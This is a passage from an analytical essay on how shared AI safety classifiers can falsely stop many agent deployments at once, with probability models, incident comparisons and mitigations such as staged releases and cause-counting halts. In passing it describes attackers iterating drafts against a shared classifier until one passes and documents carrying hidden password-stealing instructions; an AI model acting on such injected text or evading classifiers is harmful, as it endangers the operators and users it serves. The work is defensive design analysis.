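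Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable in the worst case, where reducing the chance of a joint failure on a particular input to γ requires an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ). In the example, every tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 more texts. If five companies each collected 10,000 texts, there would be a 0.7% chance that none of them had a data sheet. That chance would be the same if they pooled the texts into one set of 50,000 and all trained on it, but each company's own chance of having no data sheet would fall from 37% to 0.7%.

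In other cases the data are adequate and the failure comes from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers it starts from. If one training run in five produces a filter that misjudges the data sheet, five runs with fresh random numbers will rarely all do so. Cohen and colleagues show that this holds for "replicable" learning methods, which very probably produce exactly the same model from two different datasets if the random numbers stay the same. The choice of dataset therefore has little influence on such a method, and its mistakes depend mainly on the random numbers. Each new set of numbers gives another chance to judge the text correctly, so the probability that every run fails shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

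A vendor could in principle use this to train several versions of its classifier on one dataset and give them to different customers. The theory assumes that every text has one correct label and that the training data contain it. If the people who labelled the prompts marked data sheets as dangerous, every version would learn to block them, whatever its random start. The proofs also show only what is possible for certain learning methods, not how often existing safety filters fail together.

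### Which harmless texts could stop several filters

Separate filters are most likely to trip together on text like the gas detector's data sheet, which contains words that most developers associate with danger and falls in an area where safety policies are often vague. The experiments with exam questions and with programs both found shared failures on difficult inputs, even between models from different companies. But the friendly sentences containing slurs show that alarming words alone don't guarantee agreement, because some systems give more weight to context.

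Overlap is less likely when a false trip depends on one developer's policy or on a gap in its training. Another company's filter might well have interpreted the ambiguous verb in the Brazilian customer's message about the time clock correctly. Articles on Chinese politics can stop a DeepSeek model but not an American one. The systems also had very different standards for statements about particular political or religious groups, so these too can stop one system and not another.

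None of these experiments used the long documents, tool results and standing instructions that agents routinely read, and most of the models tested are at least a year old. Researchers could fill this gap inexpensively by sending 1,000 ordinary working documents to several current filters on the same day, repeating each request a few times to allow for random variation, and counting the documents that more than one filter blocked. If two filters each flagged 2% of the documents and their errors were unrelated, they would probably not block any of the same ones. An overlap twenty times what chance predicts would be about eight documents.

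## The odds of a simultaneous trip, and the arguments for and against sharing a classifier

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still stop many deployments at once if they share it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 deployments read the same harmless text and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false trip.

If every deployment has its own classifier and the classifiers' errors are unrelated, the text stops one deployment on average. About 37% of such texts stop none, and only about one in 10 million stops ten or more.

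Now suppose 600 of the deployments share a classifier. The average is still one false trip per text, because each deployment's own chance has not changed. But the 600 now trip together or not at all. One text in 1,000 stops all 600, and about two-thirds of texts stop no deployments.

If the deployments read 2,000 widely circulated texts a day, the shared classifier stops 600 of the deployments at once about twice a day. Without a shared classifier, a text that stops even ten deployments would turn up about once in 13 years. Each company has about two false trips a day either way, so it can't tell from its own records which case it is in.

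The model assumes that the shared classifier gives the same result at all 600 companies. In practice, the companies' software adds different text around the document, as LatchBio's tests of Fable 5.1 showed, so some of the 600 would probably keep running.

### Three levels in one step

Suppose the providers had agreed on triggers based on the number of stopped deployments. An engineer gets an alert at 10, the provider withdraws its latest change to the classifier at 50, and all 1,000 deployments pause at 200 until someone finds the cause. Unrelated false trips would almost never set off the first trigger, but a shared false trip would set off all three at once.

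The time available to respond at each level depends on how quickly the deployments read the text. If the 600 deployments read it evenly over ten minutes, one stops every second. The tenth stop triggers the alert after 10 seconds, and the two-hundredth triggers the general pause after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, probably before the engineer has understood the alert. If they read it evenly over 24 hours, the alert comes after 24 minutes and the pause after eight hours, which leaves time to correct the score.

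The general pause also halts the other 400 deployments, although their classifiers flagged nothing. As with OpenAI's strikes against accounts, the high count comes from one mistake repeated many times.

### Correlation and the size of the stops

The correlation ρ measures how closely the trips at two deployments go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For n deployments with a false-trip probability p and an average correlation ρ between pairs, the variance of the number of trips is

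np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance for unrelated trips. The bracket adds the effect of each deployment's correlation with the n − 1 others. Because n is large, even a small ρ raises the variance substantially. With 1,000 deployments and p = 0.001, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1 when ρ is 0 and about 10 when ρ is 0.1. If 600 deployments share a classifier, about 36% of all pairs are pairs of sharers, so the average ρ is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 19.

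Dividing n by the bracket gives a rough number of independent judgements. At a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 deployments are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and at 0.36 to fewer than three. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) applies the same idea to forecasting agents. Ten agents running on one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

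The standard deviation alone doesn't determine how often large stops occur. The table compares four arrangements, all with an average of one false trip per text and 2,000 texts a day.

| Arrangement | Standard deviation | Texts that stop 10 or more | Texts that stop 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares, errors unrelated | 1 | one in 13 years | practically none |
| 317 deployments share a classifier | 10 | 2 a day | 2 a day |
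| Nobody shares, but some texts look more dangerous | 10 | 36 a day | 1 a day |
| 600 deployments share a classifier | 19 | 2 a day | 2 a day |

The two middle rows both have a correlation of 0.1. The third row uses a beta-binomial distribution, in which each text has its own chance of tripping any given classifier. That chance is close to zero for most texts and substantial for a few. Graded triggers are more useful in that case, because most of the texts that stop ten deployments never stop 200. With a shared classifier, nearly every event that reaches the first level also reaches the last.

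Real classifiers flag some kinds of harmless text far more often than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on an early version of Anthropic's safeguards, reports false-positive rates of 1.50% on chemistry questions from a general exam and 26.05% on those from the graduate-level GPQA. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives without becoming easier to trick.

The assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 is plausible for everyday traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and that its successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the successor, gives the same 0.05% for production traffic. In the example, the first rate would stop the 600 deployments between seven and eight times a day, and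 the second would stop them once a day. Both versions covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower field than the classifiers on Fable 5 cover. Texts that many agents read may also differ from ordinary queries.

### Requiring two classifiers to agree

Operators could reduce false trips by stopping a deployment only when two classifiers both flag the text. If the classifiers' errors are unrelated, the chance that both flag a harmless text is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The 600 deployments sharing the pair would then stop together about once every 500 days.

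If the two classifiers' errors are correlated, the chance that both trip falsely is p<sup>2</sup> + ρp(1 − p), where p is each classifier's false-trip rate and ρ is the correlation. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.3, that is about 1 in 3,300. The second classifier reduces false trips by a factor of about 3.3, compared with 1,000 if the errors were independent, and the 600 deployments still stop together about three times in five days.

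A correlation of 0.3 is moderate, and the two filters in the earlier example about poisons and weapons have a correlation of 0.39. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although these figures compare the size of errors in probability forecasts, not yes-or-no flags. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers can overstate how diverse a system is. An operator should therefore test two classifiers on the same texts before relying on the second.

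The remedy also lets more real dangers through. If each classifier independently misses 5% of them, the two both catch 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95), so the pair misses 9.75%. A correlation of 0.3 between the misses reduces this to 8.3%. The next table applies these rates to a million texts, of which 1,000 are dangerous.

| Rule | False trips | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 999 | 50 |
| Two must agree, errors unrelated | 1 | 98 |
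| Two must agree, correlation 0.3 | 300 | 83 |

In both two-classifier cases, the operator avoids about 21 false trips for each additional danger missed. Correlation between the classifiers weakens the remedy but doesn't change this ratio, as long as false trips and misses are equally correlated. The operator could also raise the threshold of a single classifier, so a second classifier is worth adding only if raising the threshold would avoid fewer false trips for each additional danger missed.

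Longer chains make the problem worse. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017), a paper on online advertising, gives the example of ten classifiers in a row that each detect 95% of what they should. Because all ten must agree, the chain detects only about 60%.

A chain of classifiers misses fewer dangerous exchanges if its first stage flags liberally. Anthropic screens all traffic with a detector that uses little compute and reads the model's internal activity. It sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger system instead of refusing them, so the first detector can raise many false flags without bothering users. If the first stage missed 0.5% of dangerous exchanges and the second missed 5%, the chain would miss about 5.5%, assuming independent errors. Anthropic also found that its internal detector and its external classifier picked up different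 things. But all the model's customers share both stages, so a better chain makes simultaneous false trips rarer without reducing the number of customers each one can affect.

### When everyone should stop

Suppose 600 deployments read a document with hidden instructions to steal passwords, so a simultaneous trip would be correct, and each classifier catches 95% of such attacks. If the deployments use separate classifiers with unrelated errors, about 30 miss the attack. If they share one classifier, all 600 miss the same 5% of attacks and catch the rest.

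The average is 30 in both cases, but attackers don't choose their texts at random. With access to the shared classifier, they can test drafts until one passes, then publish it for all 600 deployments to read. Separate classifiers only partly protect against this. Ghanem cites research in which attacks designed for one model also defeated others to the extent that their structures were similar.

Sharing a classifier is more useful when a single answer is enough to do harm. Someone looking for instructions to make a nerve agent needs only one deployment to provide them. If they send the same request to ten deployments whose classifiers each independently miss 5% of such requests, there is a 40% chance that at least one deployment answers. If all ten share a classifier, the chance stays at 5%.

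Cohen and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to hiring. A person who applies to several firms that use nearly identical models can get little more than one try. This is unfair to a qualified applicant, but it is an argument for sharing a safety classifier, because a person seeking help with a weapon should not get a new try at each deployment.

The benefit of sharing a classifier depends on how many deployments don't use it. In the example, 400 of the 1,000 have their own classifiers, and an attacker who again tries ten of those has a 40% chance of success. Refusals by the other 600 then give very little protection. Anthropic's July safeguard on Fable 5 had this weakness, because several other models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The harm from a false trip doesn't depend on the deployments outside the shared system, since the 600 stop whether or not the other 400 do.

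Even an accurate shared classifier may produce mostly false simultaneous trips. Suppose that one in 10,000 widely read texts is a real attack, and that the classifier catches it but also wrongly flags about ten of the others. Only about 9% of the resulting simultaneous stops would be correct, so an operator could not assume that a large stop means real danger.

With separate classifiers, the number of trips would show whether a text was an attack. An attack would stop about 950 of the 1,000 deployments, while a harmless text would usually stop one or none. When 600 deployments share a classifier, the number of them that stop doesn't help distinguish an attack from a false alarm, but the other 400 still provide evidence. About 380 of those would also stop on a real attack, and nearly all would keep running on a false alarm. The companies would have to compare their trips to use this evidence.

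### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

The best-known formal argument against sharing comes from a model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). Two firms hire one person each from the same group of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

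Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that using the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does, and still lead to worse hires overall. When both firms use it, the second to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it would assess the remaining candidates afresh and might correct a mistake in the algorithm's ranking.

In a small example of the effect, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Each firm's evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of one firm's hire under the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely.

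| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 1.242 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm gives the higher value in both columns, so both firms choose it and get 1.236. They would have got 1.242 if both had kept their own evaluators.

The proof relies on two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in either ranking must still be better on average than the second candidate in that ranking. The firm that hires second must also benefit when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets these conditions, but some other models do not. In the Plackett-Luce model, another common way to describe rankings, sharing makes no difference. With certain kinds of error, a firm can do better by using its competitor's ranking.

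The losses in the paper's examples are modest. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, the hires are worth about 4% less in total. In another, with three firms, the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Part of their point is that these losses occur in normal conditions, without any sudden failure, so people may not notice them.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that, in a more general version of the model, firms that choose their rankings in their own interest still make hires whose total value is at least half of the best possible total. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg from the earlier paper.) The proof assumes that each ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. The loss can be arbitrarily large if there is no limit on how far rankings can violate this assumption.

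The theorem doesn't apply to safety filters because they don't compete for texts the way firms compete for candidates. Once one firm hires a candidate, the next firm can't, but a thousand agents can all read the same data sheet. The limit on the loss doesn't apply either, because it assumes that no candidate is worth less than zero, and letting a dangerous request through can do enormous harm.

A fresh assessment is also valuable to operators who retry a refused request with a second provider. Each company, however, has a reason to choose the most accurate classifier it can buy, even if many others have already chosen it. None of them bears the consequences of the larger simultaneous stops that result.

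### The defence of a shared algorithm

Manish Raghavan also co-wrote, with Hedden, the most detailed defence of algorithmic monoculture. They first consider the objection that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere, and reply that the number of jobs is fixed. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A candidate the first firm passes over can still be the second firm's top choice.

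This reply depends on a limited number of places, and a safety filter has no such limit. It passes every text that scores below its threshold, and passing one doesn't leave less room for others. Professional biologists who could not use Fable 5, for example, did not free up a place for anyone else. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, different algorithms would give more people a job. They consider this unrealistic for hiring, but safety filters do work this way. Hedden and Raghavan also concede that a shared ranking would be more exclusionary for film awards, since every jury could choose the same actor. The exclusion objection therefore still applies to safety filters.

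Competition might make providers less likely to all refuse the same harmless requests. Hedden and Raghavan expect award shows to look for different winners, because nobody would watch a second show with the same result. An AI provider can likewise win customers by refusing fewer harmless requests. But it may do so by lowering its safety standards, and other providers' refusals then protect less because people can take harmful requests to it instead.

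Their point about finding faults applies well to shared classifiers. Investigators can trace a bad pattern to its source more easily when one algorithm makes all the decisions than when many algorithms interact to produce the pattern. Suppose operators report 1% of their false trips. A text that stops one deployment will probably go unreported, but one that stops 600 has a 99.8% chance of being reported at least once. The provider can then correct the classifier for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. With 600 separate classifiers, up to 600 developers would have to find and fix their own mistakes.

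A report helps only if someone acts on it, as the Colombian police cartoon in Meta's image bank showed.

Hedden and Raghavan also discuss whether a single algorithm encourages gaming, or improving one's score without becoming a better candidate. They find arguments on both sides. With many algorithms, a candidate can still choose one firm and game its system, and combining several algorithms into one makes gaming less rewarding. The first point matters more for safety filters, because an attacker who needs only one answer will look for the weakest filter. But an attacker who wants to reach many agents at once gains more from defeating a shared filter.

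They take the loss of information more seriously. Separate algorithms capture different information about the candidates, and a single algorithm of similar quality loses some of it. They propose ensembling, which combines many algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the shared ensemble chose the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They doubt that building such an ensemble is always practical, since someone has to pay for all the separate assessments.

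An ensemble of safety classifiers could also be more accurate than any of its members. But if every deployment relies on the same ensemble, its remaining mistakes still stop all of them together. Ensembling addresses the main objection in hiring, which concerns the quality of decisions, but it does not make simultaneous stops any smaller.

Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that a shared algorithm may stop learning. If every firm ignores a type of candidate, nobody discovers that some of them are excellent. They prove that, in a simplified model with many rounds of choices, separate groups are more likely than a single one to find the best option. Safety filters face a weaker form of this problem. If every deployment blocks toxicology, nobody sees that most of the requests would have been harmless in use. But experts can judge a blocked text by reading it, without letting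 an agent act on it, whereas an employer learns little about a candidate's work without hiring them.

### Fewer stops or smaller ones

Better accuracy is the most practical reason to share a classifier. A large provider can collect more examples and afford a bigger classifier than most of its customers could. Suppose 600 companies each check the same 2,000 texts a day. If each built its own classifier with a false-trip rate of 1 in 200, and the errors were unrelated, they would have 6,000 false trips a day in total. A shared classifier with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would reduce the total to 1,200. But those 1,200 would come from just two texts, each tripping all 600 companies, while with separate classifiers each text would trip only about three companies.

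If 600 simultaneous stops do 600 times as much harm as one, sharing a classifier leads to one-fifth as much harm from stops as using separate classifiers. If the harm grows with the square of the number stopped, so that two simultaneous stops do four times as much harm as one, sharing leads to about 30 times as much harm as using separate classifiers. The two arrangements lead to equal harm if doubling the number of simultaneous stops multiplies the harm by about 2.5.

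Some harms grow faster than the number of stops. Fallback models can run out of capacity, affected customers wait for the same human reviewers, and agents that depend on a halted agent may have to stop too. Other harms grow more slowly, because one diagnosis and correction can restart all 600 deployments. The balance will differ between a research assistant that can wait an hour and agents that handle payments or hospital supplies. Nobody appears to have measured these harms for AI deployments, so the model can estimate how large and how frequent the stops would be under given assumptions, but not whether sharing a classifier is worth it.

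## What the cases have in common, and which measures limit the damage

The table compares the main cases and a faulty July 2024 update from CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on millions of Windows computers.

| Case | Shared part | Trigger | Extent of the stop | Level skipped | Time to recover | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, January 2009 | List of dangerous sites | The entry "/" | Warnings on every search result | Warning about a single site | About 40 minutes per user | Google promised to check new lists |
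| German solar plants, until 2012 | Cut-off at 50.2 Hz | None; the shutdown never happened | About 9 GW at risk | Gradual reduction of output | None needed | Gradual reduction or staggered cut-offs |
| US stock market, August 2015 | Pause rules and share prices | Heavy selling and late openings | 1,278 trading halts | None; the narrow pauses multiplied | At least 5 minutes per halt | Better reference price |
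| Virginia data centres, July 2024 | Similar counters | Voltage dips from one faulty line | About 1,500 MW | None at each site, but the sites escalated together | Hours | Ride-through rules on the way |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | File of attack patterns | Mismatched number of fields | About 8.5 million computers | Rejection of the bad file | About 10 days for 99% | Staged release |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Bot detector's feature file | Oversized file | Sites that used the detector | Use of the last good file | About 3 hours for most traffic | Gradual configuration changes |
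| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI's cyber monitor | A bug, according to users | Unknown number of accounts on a weaker model | Check of the single request | Unknown | Notices and more request-level checks |
| Claude test phrase, early 2026 | Refusal behaviour of Claude models | A phrase on public pages | Most Claude conversations that read it | Omission of the one page | 12 hours for one agent, by its own account | Anthropic disabled the phrase |
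| Discord, May to July 2026 | Image matching | False matches and a bug | About 8,400 accounts | Pause on uploads | Up to about 2 months | Discord promised better safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic's classifiers | Broad rules at launch | Almost all biology requests | A weaker model's answer, for customers without a fallback | About 2 months | Retrained classifier |

Google and Cloudflare had no intermediate level that could have contained the fault. Discord had one, but a bug bypassed it. In Virginia, the two levels acted in the right order, but both responded to the same dips.

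### Wrong judgements, wrong entries and broken components

A wrong judgement affects only deployments that receive the kind of text the classifier misclassifies. Fable 5's launch classifiers, for example, blocked biologists while most other customers worked normally. Anyone who reads the blocked text can see the mistake, but correcting it can take weeks because the developer may have to retrain the classifier.

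A wrong list entry can cover as little as one cartoon, as at Meta, or as much as every website, as at Google. Once someone has found the entry, deleting it takes minutes. Finding it, correcting other companies' copies and reversing what software has already done because of it take longer.

A broken component can stop everything that passes through it, whatever the content, so operators learn nothing from reading the blocked texts. They usually notice such a failure quickly and can repair it by restoring an earlier version. The CrowdStrike failure was harder to repair because it disabled the computers that needed the fix.

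These differences determine which measures help. For instance, a second classifier can correct a wrong judgement, but keeping the last good file helps only if the new one is unreadable.

### Staged release of updates

CrowdStrike's customers install a sensor, a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. The company updates it with new software versions and with small files of attack patterns, which let it respond quickly to new threats. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new software versions already went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The pattern files had neither protection. Cloudflare made the same exception for its configuration changes until its own outages, 16 months after CrowdStrike's.

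At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern file that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Earlier patterns of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the July patterns required a particular value there. The sensor read past the end of its list, and the whole computer crashed because part of the sensor runs in the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because the program expected the sensor to supply 21 values.

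CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to companies that run critical services. Withdrawing the file did not repair the affected computers, so Microsoft published instructions and scripts for repairing them by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online by July 29.

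If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of these machines and stopped when they crashed, the fault would have affected about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. It now releases pattern files to larger and larger groups, called rings. After each step it waits and checks for crashes, slower performance and sudden increases in false detections. Customers can set different schedules for test systems and critical machines, or keep a particular version of the content, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike's outage impact IT teams* (2025) reports that one customer, the University of Alabama, decided to update its test systems first, then its less critical systems and finally the rest.

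Microsoft also requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates to Windows computers gradually, using deployment rings and monitoring (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). Microsoft's David Weston says in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that companies that can't meet the requirements can't be partners and lose access to "these systems".

The same method would work for safety classifiers and blocklists, but the provider would have to monitor trips as well as errors. Suppose a classifier normally flags one harmless text in 1,000 and a bad update doubles that rate. In a first ring that handles 10,000 harmless texts, the provider would see about 20 false trips instead of 10, which is a little over three standard deviations above normal. If the update instead made the classifier wrongly block only safety data sheets, and one text in 10,000 is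 a data sheet, the ring would produce one extra trip on average. The provider would miss that unless it also tested the update on a collection of data sheets.

Staged release takes time. If a new attack is spreading, customers in the last ring wait longest for protection, and customers who keep an old version may never get it. The schedule also has to give the provider enough time to notice a problem, as Google's 13-minute rollout showed. But staged releases can be frequent. Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of its Workers software in one week, often with several moving through the network in parallel.

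### Different thresholds and delays

The *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2012), Germany's ordinance on the solar retrofit, sets out how to make devices respond differently. Inverters should preferably reduce their output gradually. Staggered cut-offs are for older models on the low-voltage network that can't do this without a replacement. Network operators must set each of these to cut off at one of 16 frequencies between 50.25 and 51 Hz, spreading a region's capacity evenly across them. If all 9 GW had used these settings, each step would have disconnected about 0.56 GW, well below the 3 GW reserve.

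Someone has to assign the values, since plant owners who choose for themselves may all choose the same one. The ordinance gives that task to the companies that run the long-distance grid.

Suppose 600 AI deployments share a classifier, but their thresholds are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8. A harmless text that scores 0.5 stops the 150 deployments whose thresholds are below 0.5. A text that scores 0.9 still stops all 600.

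Different thresholds also protect customers unequally, because a lower threshold causes more false trips and a higher one misses more dangers. A provider that assigned thresholds at random would have trouble explaining a high threshold to a customer who suffered an attack because of it.

Random delays avoid that problem. An agent that doesn't need a document urgently could wait a random time before opening it, which would give the provider a chance to correct a false trip before most agents reached the text. All the agents would eventually judge the document by the same standard, but the work would take longer.

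Building in such differences from the start is cheaper than adding them later. According to FNN, about 315,000 solar installations needed new settings, so its cost estimate works out to roughly 200 to 560 euros per installation. Changing a software threshold doesn't require a visit from an electrician, but it can still force customers to repeat their own tests.

### A graded response in place of a halt

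A flagged agent can often keep running under tighter limits instead of stopping. It could switch to a weaker model, lose access to payments and email, or ask for approval before each action. Frichette, who documented the Claude test phrase, suggests fallbacks for a refused request, such as using stored content, applying a fixed rule or passing the request to a human.

The power grid provides the best evidence that gradual responses work on a large scale. Since 2018, Europe has required solar inverters to reduce their output gradually, and Clean Energy Wire reports that this has already helped to stabilise the grid's frequency. Anthropic's fallback gives language models a similar middle level between full service and a complete stop, but its capacity is limited.

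Grid operators deal with limited capacity by arranging in advance who will stop first. BMWi describes a scheme that Germany introduced in 2013, in which grid operators invited bids from companies willing to give up a total of 3,000 MW of consumption. Half of this consumption had to disconnect within seconds and the other half within 15 minutes. Companies were paid for being ready and paid again if they disconnected.

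An AI provider could offer a lower price to customers whose agents can wait. If a false trip sent 600 deployments to a fallback model with room for 350, and 250 had agreed to pause, the other 350 would still get answers. Without such an agreement, the provider would refuse requests based on when they arrived, regardless of urgency, and an agent ordering hospital supplies might lose its place to one that summarises newsletters.

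A middle level between normal operation and a full stop is dangerous when the classifier was right to trip. An agent that has read hidden instructions to steal passwords could still do damage with a weaker model, so the response should first remove the tools the attack would need. Removing access to passwords and outgoing messages limits the damage more than changing the model does.

### Local override with human review

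In a local override, someone at the affected company reads the text and lets the agent continue. The override applies only to that text in that deployment, so a bad decision doesn't spread, and the company doesn't have to wait for the provider.

A reviewer who sees the classifier's verdict first is a weaker check. Ghanem points out that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view no longer judges independently of it. It would be better to ask the reviewer for a decision on the text before revealing the score.

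If 600 companies each spend five minutes reviewing the same text, the reviews take 50 hours in total. A single reviewer at the provider could clear the text for everyone in five minutes, but could also release 600 agents by mistake. Suppose the text is a real attack and each reviewer has a 5% chance of approving it. Separate reviewers would release about 30 agents, while a central reviewer would have a 5% chance of releasing all 600.

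Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also get used to approving flagged requests. Some restrictions, such as those on help with biological weapons, shouldn't have a local override, because the operator could be the one seeking that help and would approve its own request.

### A second classifier of different origin

Requiring two classifiers to agree before a stop reduces false trips but lets more dangers through. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the requirement loses much of its benefit, so the main practical problem is finding a second classifier whose mistakes differ from the first's.

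Buying from another company isn't enough to make two AI systems independent. Ghanem lists six things that the systems can share: data, model ancestry, training and vendor, surrounding software, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Switching companies changes only the training and vendor and part of the model ancestry.

An operator can adapt Ghanem's test for shared mistakes in software to false trips. The operator measures how often the second classifier flags harmless texts that the first wrongly flagged, then divides that by the second's flag rate for harmless texts in general. In the earlier example of two filters that both reacted to poisons and weapons, the operator would see from the ratio of 20 that the second is a poor backup.

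The second check could also use a completely different method. For example, a program could verify that a data sheet has a valid signature from a known manufacturer without interpreting its wording, so words like "lethal" would have no effect. This check would be useless for unsigned pages and would wrongly accept a sheet if someone had broken into the manufacturer's systems. Every extra check adds cost and delay, and an operator has to decide what happens if only one of the two checks is available.

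### An alarm that compares deployments

Suppose someone could see the trips of 1,000 companies that each have about two false trips a day. If the trips were unrelated, they would total about 1.4 a minute. If 600 deployments stopped within ten minutes, the rate would rise to about 60 a minute, and the common cause would be obvious almost at once.

Outside monitoring already does this for network failures. During the Cloudflare outage, ThousandEyes saw a large share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it monitors fail within minutes, and could tell that the network connections worked but the services' servers were returning errors. The same method would miss refusals that arrive with a success code, as Fable 5's do. A monitoring company could instead send harmless test documents through many AI services every few minutes and record which services refused them.

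Most public advice on refusals concerns single operators. Frichette recommends setting an alert for sudden increases in refusals and isolating sessions where they keep occurring. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that the model's own decisions to decline also appear as refusals. An operator who records the category of each refusal can tell whether 50 refusals came from the biology classifier or from several sources.

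Providers can see trips across all their customers, so they could run such an alarm for their own classifiers without companies sharing data with each other. Comparing trips across providers is harder because refusal records reveal what companies are working on, and a public feed would show attackers which texts get through. Sharing only hourly totals for each classifier would reduce both problems, but it would also make the alarm slower and omit the text that caused the trips.

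### An orderly restart

Disruption can continue after the fault is repaired. Prince reports that repeated login attempts worsened the backlog after Cloudflare's repair, and that the company had to add capacity to clear it.

Suppose 600 agents each send 40 requests an hour and stop for one hour. If every request waits, 24,000 have piled up by the time the agents restart. A provider with 20% spare capacity can handle 4,800 extra requests an hour, so it needs five hours to clear the backlog. If all the agents keep retrying during that time, clearing it takes longer.

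The German ordinance prevents the equivalent problem on the grid by making inverters with staggered cut-offs reconnect in steps too. Each one can reconnect only when the frequency has fallen back to that inverter's threshold, and then has to wait at least 30 seconds so that it doesn't switch on and off repeatedly.

Before restarting any agents, each operator should remove the text that caused the stop from stored conversations, as with the Claude test phrase. Operators could then restart agents in groups of 60, with a few minutes between groups and a random delay for each agent. The first group would also test the repair. If those agents were stopped again, the other 540 would stay paused. If the original stop was correct, someone should also check what the agents did before it.

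Restarting requires working tools and people who know how to use them. Cloudflare's engineers depend on its own security products to reach its systems, so the company built backup access for 18 key services and practised with more than 200 people on April 7, 2026. It also now updates customers at regular intervals during an incident, even when there is nothing new. CrowdStrike's sensors can now detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode automatically. But a slow restart keeps customers in the last group offline after the fault has gone, and some will try to bypass the queue.

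### A wide halt that counts causes

A halt for the whole ecosystem would normally depend on how many safeguards had tripped, but that number can be misleading. InvestmentNews reported that on August 24, 2015, 327 exchange-traded products accounted for 1,058 of the 1,278 trading halts, averaging a little over three each, while about 80% of such products never halted.

In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 deployments shared a classifier, so one false trip passed the threshold of 200 stopped deployments and set off a general pause. A better rule would count how many independent classifiers had flagged the same text. If the other 400 deployments were split evenly among four other classifiers, a trip on any of the five would count as one signal, whether it stopped 100 deployments or 600.

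| Signals about one text | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 | The classifier's provider checks the text and withdraws its latest update if necessary |
| 2 | All operators get a warning, and agents that have read the text need approval for payments and other irreversible actions |
| 3 or more | All 1,000 deployments pause |

If the shared classifier misjudges the gas detector's data sheet, the 600 deployments that use it still stop, but the other 400 keep working. The provider gets the first alert and has time to act because further trips of the same classifier don't add to the count. The rule restores selectivity, meaning that a fault in one classifier stops only the deployments that use it.

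If each classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 texts, their errors are unrelated, and they check 2,000 texts a day, three classifiers would wrongly flag the same text about once in 137 years. The old rule would pause everyone about twice a day. If each classifier independently catches 95% of real attacks, at least three would flag an attack 99.9% of the time.

The result for false pauses depends heavily on the classifiers' errors being independent. Suppose 20 of the day's 2,000 texts look alarming, and each classifier wrongly flags one in ten of those and none of the others. Each classifier's average false-positive rate is still 1 in 1,000, and the correlation between any two classifiers is only about 0.1. But three or more would wrongly flag the same text about once every six days. Requiring four signals would reduce this to about once every 109 days, but the share of attacks that trigger a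 pause would fall to 97.7%, even if the classifiers missed attacks independently.

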